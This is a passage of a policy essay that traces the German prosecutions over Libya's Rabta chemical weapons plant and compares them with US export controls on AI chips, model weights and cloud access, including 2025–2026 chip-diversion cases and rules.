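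He faced charges of exporting without a licence and evading income tax. Prosecutors could not charge him with helping Libya to make chemical weapons, because the law that made this a crime dated from November 1990 and could not apply retroactively. Even the export charge required proof of actual harm. Peter Wechsung, the Mannheim prosecutor, argued that West Germany's foreign relations had suffered gravely, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. The foreign ministry had confirmed considerable harm in January 1989, at the height of the quarrel with Washington. Much of that harm arose because the exports were exposed, so the same shipments would probably have been much harder to prosecute if the Americans had kept quiet.

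The trial opened on 11 June 1990 (Stars and Stripes, *Trial starts in Libya plant scandal*, 1990) and lasted eleven days. The judge told Hippenstiel-Imhausen that he had knowingly supplied an installation "suitable" for producing poison gas weapons. The export list also used the word "suitable". The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

The maximum for the export offence of supplying the plant was then three years, so a single count cannot account for his whole sentence. The maximum for tax evasion, which he committed by hiding the profits, was higher, at five years, or ten in serious cases. Unless the court counted several export offences, the tax charge must have contributed a good part of the total.

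In October 1991 the Mannheim court sentenced three of his colleagues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. Lang, the company's senior chemist, who had confessed to knowing since 1986, received 16 months in prison and a fine of more than $100,000. Friedrich Schoeffel, a 68-year-old engineer who had helped design the plant, received 14 months and a fine of $45,000. Berndt, who claimed to have been deceived, received a suspended sentence of ten months and a fine of $5,000. Lang still faced a fraud charge for allegedly misrepresenting the project to obtain government research funding, which, if true, would mean that the West German state had helped to pay for Rabta.

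None of these four men worked for Salzgitter. Wechsung said that 12 more cases were pending.

According to Zanders, prosecutors in the Australia Group countries won a case against only one company between 1984 and early 1990. This was Melchemie, a small Dutch trading firm that had shipped listed chemicals to Iraq. It paid a fine of 100,000 guilders and faced a year's closure if it repeated the offence.

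### What complicity requires

Hippenstiel-Imhausen went to prison for his own export and tax offences, which is not the same as being complicit in Libya's weapons programme. The International Commission of Jurists, a Geneva-based organisation of judges and lawyers, published an influential account of corporate complicity in 2008. Its expert panel's report, *Corporate Complicity and Legal Accountability*, sets three conditions. The company's conduct must make an abuse possible, worse or easier to commit. The company must want this result, know of the risk, be wilfully blind to it, or be in a position where it should have known. It must also be close enough to the abuser, through geography or the length and nature of their dealings.

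Wilful blindness is more culpable than negligence. A wilfully blind manager suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, while a negligent one fails to suspect what a careful person would have. Hippenstiel-Imhausen knew the truth, as did Lang from 1986 onwards, and acting with knowledge is neither wilful blindness nor negligence.

How culpable Salzgitter was depends on which evidence one accepts. If five engineers overlooked a strange word, the company was at most negligent. If some of them were among the specialists who doubted the Hong Kong story in 1985, and they carried on without asking, that was wilful blindness. If they discussed the Libyan site with Imhausen, they knew at least that they were working for Libya. Checking would not have been difficult. In January 1989 Salzgitter's engineers needed less than two weeks to establish that the Hong Kong factory did not match their plans,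 and a visit in 1985 or 1986 would have shown them either the wrong building or none at all.

Knowledge can also be scattered through a company so that no one employee has all of it. Beer and colleagues cited a *Der Spiegel* report that one Siemens branch had refused to sell control systems to Berge Balanian, a trader suspected of buying for Libya in the early 1990s, and that another branch had sold them to him. If complicity requires that some individual knew the whole story, a large company can escape responsibility because its branches do not share information. That excuse is much weaker under the panel's broader test of what the company should have known.

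However, the broader test has to allow for what an outsider could realistically discover. The BND had satellite pictures and help from allied intelligence services, yet it persisted in identifying the wrong site for five years, so it would be unreasonable to expect a manufacturer of cooling equipment to do better.

Rabta also fits the panel's account imperfectly because the panel was concerned with gross human rights abuses, and no independent source has confirmed that Libya used gas from the plant on anyone. Making the gas broke no treaty at the time. The suppliers had created a serious danger, but it is harder to identify an abuse in which they were accomplices.

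Sales to Iraq are a clearer case because Iraq used its gas. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for supplying Iraq with thiodiglycol, the chemical Phillips had sold. He kept supplying it after the gas attacks became public, which was when Phillips stopped. The court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because it could not establish that he knew of any genocidal intent.

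Proving what companies knew apparently remained difficult in the later Libyan cases. Beer and colleagues asked the government whether prosecutors had dropped investigations of three German companies in April 1994 because the companies had not knowingly supplied a military project. The equipment was for the tunnels at Tarhuna, and one company had reportedly sold two tunnelling machines through Thailand.

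## What does Rabta show about export controls on AI chips and models?

Writers on AI policy often compare advanced chips with weapon ingredients, but they do not seem to have used Rabta as an example. A brief search of the web and research preprints found no AI policy text that mentions the plant or Imhausen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and likens them to the chemical precursors that the Australia Group controls. Chips supply the computing power used to train and run AI models. They are physical objects and very hard to make, so the paper argues that governments can track them and keep them from dangerous buyers. It also credits export controls with helping to keep catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare.

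Rabta only partly supports this. The Australia Group was already operating when Libya made about 30 tons of mustard gas. Unsuitable equipment and a shortage of people who could repair and finish the plant seem to have held Libya back more than any lack of precursors.

A chip is also more like a reaction vessel than a precursor. A chemical factory uses up its precursors and has to buy more, which gives the authorities another chance to stop it. A chip can train one model after another until it is obsolete, so cutting off a buyer who already has thousands achieves less. The closer parallels with Rabta that follow are new, and they depend on the accuracy of the facts behind them.

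### A false customer in Southeast Asia

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls define the restricted chips by performance thresholds, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. This list-based control suits chips better than it suited chemical plants. A pump for nerve agents may be identical to a pump for dyes, but a seller of Nvidia's best chips knows from the model number that exporting them to China requires a licence. Smugglers therefore have to lie about the goods or the customer.

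In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro Computer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that many of them travelled from the United States through Taiwan to Southeast Asia and then, in unmarked boxes, to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

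The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the co-founder denies the charges. The Taiwan manager is still at large, and neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

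Prosecutors say the conspirators put thousands of non-working replica servers in a warehouse for inspectors to see. The replicas served much the same purpose as Imhausen's second factory in Hong Kong. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, and prosecutors say these were the replicas. An inspector would have learned more by switching on a few of them than by counting them all. In the Imhausen case, the head of the company ran the deception himself, whereas in the server case, Super Micro's own compliance department was allegedly one of the targets.

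Other cases are smaller but follow the same pattern. Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of chips. In a Florida case, the Department of Justice alleges that a front company called Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property deal, bought chips for China. The company allegedly delivered 400 of them in its first two consignments, which went through Malaysia and Thailand.

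Conspiring to break the US export control statute carries up to 20 years in prison, far more than the three-year maximum that Hippenstiel-Imhausen's export offence carried in Germany. Actual sentences may be much shorter. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reported that a California court imposed a year and a day, less than Imhausen's chief chemist received.

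Some exporters chose false destinations because exports to those countries needed no licence. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the papers named Malaysia or Singapore, when exports to either country needed no licence. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has also required a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

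That exemption may prove a weak point. A week after the rule took effect, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relayed a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A subsidiary of a company in China would not qualify for the exemption, but an American company with Chinese shareholders might. Germany's exemption for OECD countries had a similar fault, because it relied on the customer's address to show the goods were safe.

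### Using a chip without importing it

Imhausen's sale of plans was legal because German law controlled the plant but not the knowledge of how to build it. Until recently, US chip rules had a comparable gap. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on the same chip in another country and use it over the internet. The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

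The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted its November 2026 rule to stop companies getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later, even if its operator had no part in the original export.

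"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is a small number for AI development. At 40 per cent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold US regulators once used to identify the most advanced models.

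The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. A customer could perhaps stay below it by renting from several unconnected providers, though this would work better for running many copies of a model than for training a large one. Germany's 1984 rule on chemical plants had the same problem, because it exempted contracts of up to 30,000 marks.

Giving someone access to a finished model is even less like exporting goods. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful. A user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Under US rules, showing controlled technology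 to a foreigner counts as an export only if the technology is actually released, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2016 that potential access did not count as release.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. According to the essay, software raises the same difficulty. A skilled programmer can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as releasing the source.

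The courts had little time to settle the matter. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that one company sued on 23 June and that Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June after a review. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes the department's letter to Anthropic, which said a licence was "no longer required" for either model.

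### A threshold for model weights

The United States briefly put model weights on its control list. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an entry for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the entry for weights.

Even if the entry had survived, it might have missed models it was meant to cover. Its threshold was based on the number of operations used to train a model, which is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so models as capable as those the threshold once covered can fall below it.

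Germany's experience suggests that replacing the number with a description would bring other problems. The 1984 change from "specially constructed" to "suitable" chemical plants matched the actual danger much more closely, but officials and experts disagreed about which equipment qualified. A developer can count training operations before releasing a model, but whether the model is "suitable" for designing a weapon is a matter of judgement, and the answer can change as people find new ways to use the model.

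Critics go further and call compute a poor proxy for harm, because a small model trained on the right biological data could be more dangerous than a much larger one trained to write advertisements. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which is about military uses of AI, therefore argues that export controls would be effective only if regulators looked closely at training data.

But this is a stronger argument against thresholds for models than against controls on chips. Developers still need a lot of compute to run experiments and to serve a model to many users. Withholding chips can slow a rival's whole programme without anyone having to judge which of its models are dangerous. Slowing a whole programme is a different aim from stopping a particular weapon, and much broader than anything the German controls attempted.

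### How far the old catch-all rules reach

The US catch-all rules that followed Rabta and the Gulf crisis already apply to chips, so even an ordinary chip needs a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a chemical weapons programme. A companion rule restricts what American citizens, residents and companies ("US persons") may do to support such programmes, even if they export nothing. In October 2022 the US government extended this rule to cover help with making advanced chips in China. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that both rules might apply to training AI models for Chinese companies, but only where someone knew the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

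The order to Anthropic was issued under related rules. Commerce triggered the licence requirement by writing to Anthropic in confidence, instead of relying on what the company already knew. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. Commerce did not explain in the letter what military-intelligence use it had in mind.

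Catch-all rules can in principle cover models too. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that controlled technical data could include algorithms, training data and trained models. Ordinary controls on technology apply only if the technology is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance, which would seldom be true of a general-purpose model. Catch-all controls have no such requirement, but they apply only where there is a forbidden end use, such as chemical weapons. Information in the public domain is generally exempt, which would probably include model weights that anyone can download.

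| What the supplier provides | US position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips sent to China | Licence required; since January 2026 the government has been open to licensing Nvidia's H200 |
| Advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Licence required, except for qualifying buyers with US headquarters |
| Advanced chips for a data centre serving Chinese companies | Licence required above the threshold if the exporter knows |
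| Model weights | No list entry of their own; catch-all rules may apply |
| Answers from a model over the internet | No general licence requirement; the June order to Anthropic is withdrawn |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Washington reopened H200 sales in the same month that Congress was showing more interest in restricting remote access. The institute thought this sent mixed signals about what the United States was trying to accomplish with these rules.

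### How a model differs from a chemical plant

Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, which nobody can do with a chemical plant. In this respect the weights are like the plans that Imhausen sold, but they are far more complete. Libya had the plans and still could not finish the plant without foreign engineers, whereas a buyer with stolen weights needs only suitable computers and ordinary technical skill. Export controls can do little once weights are public. *Mind the Gap* notes that the United States tightly controlled exports of strong encryption, which is also information, until a long debate in the 1990s led it to relax the controls.

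A copied model still needs chips to run. A thief with one small cluster can use a large model, but not on the scale of a company with several data centres, so chip controls limit the damage. They do little against a user who needs only a few good answers, for example about how to make a pathogen. Against that user, the developer's security before the theft matters much more than any export licence.

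Most uses of AI are legitimate, but the same was true of most of the equipment at Rabta, and control was still possible there. A more serious difficulty is that AI use leaves less physical evidence of its purpose. The BND could recognise Rabta's purpose from the construction drawings. A data centre that trains a medical assistant looks the same from outside as one that trains a system for cyberattacks, and one model may do both jobs. The evidence is in the data, the prompts and the users' plans, which do not appear in satellite images.

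Governments have also not agreed on what AI should never be used for. The Geneva Protocol had long banned the use of chemical weapons in war, so a supplier in the 1980s could at least understand what the controls were meant to prevent. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) examines the later Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a possible lesson for AI governance. That body has 193 member states and can carry out challenge inspections, but it relies on a treaty that prohibits making and holding the weapons. AI has no such treaty, so preventing misuse depends mostly on suppliers' governments, as it did at Rabta.

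The new US rule on data centres avoids the need for the missing agreement because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters. BIS calls it an end-use control, but a Chinese hospital chain and a Chinese weapons laboratory would count equally towards the threshold. The rule is much easier to apply than a test of purpose, but it restricts a lot of harmless work and does not cover dangerous customers from countries that are not on the list.

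Governments could instead name a few narrow uses, starting with those the catch-all rules already cover, such as help with chemical and biological weapons. More governments would agree to this, but it would not satisfy officials whose real aim is to keep China behind in AI generally.

Other countries would have to cooperate in either case. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes layered controls: compute thresholds, limits on what users may ask of a model and at what scale, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. It warns that if each country builds these controls alone, evasion will occur in the gaps between jurisdictions. Belgium's unlicensed transit trade was one such gap, and another was that Swiss firms could sell plans that German firms could not.

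### What checking the customer would involve

The November rule depends on what the exporter knows. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a court can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. Under this standard, Salzgitter's engineers could not have defended themselves by saying they never asked about Hong Kong if they had strong reasons to doubt that the plant was meant for there. But a manufacturer of cooling equipment that received an ordinary order with no warning signs would still not be liable.

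A serious duty to check would require a chip maker to find out who will use the chips as well as who is paying for them, and to check again after delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that export controls depend on verifying the end user after the sale and detecting diversion through third countries, but don't provide a way to do either, so mechanisms in the hardware are needed. A chip that could prove its identity and rough location would have made the replica servers useless, but it would also let the manufacturer or a government track honest customers.

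Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would appoint a compliance officer who would report to its chief executive and board, according to EconoTimes. By then, Congress was also examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation of chip diversion in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Cloud companies can reasonably be expected to know more about their customers than chip makers do. A supplier to Rabta usually saw one order, while a cloud company bills its customers every month and can measure how much compute they use. Under the new rule, it would have to trace each large customer to its ultimate parent, add up the use across linked data centres and watch for changes of ownership. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison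 Foerster says some of the government's claims about whether their earlier business was legal are contestable.

The provider can follow this rule without monitoring what its customers do, because the rule depends on where they are headquartered. To comply with a ban on particular uses, such as designing a pathogen, the provider would have to examine prompts or training data, and many lawful customers would object for good commercial reasons. The law would also have to specify how much checking is required. Otherwise, cautious firms will refuse customers from whole countries, and careless firms won't check at all.

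Cloud and model companies have an advantage that Rabta's suppliers lacked, because they can end a customer's access within minutes of learning who the customer is. Once the German equipment was in Libya, Bonn had no legal way to recover it. Anthropic's response in June 2026 showed that cutting off access can be fast but also blunt, since Americans lost the two models along with everyone else.
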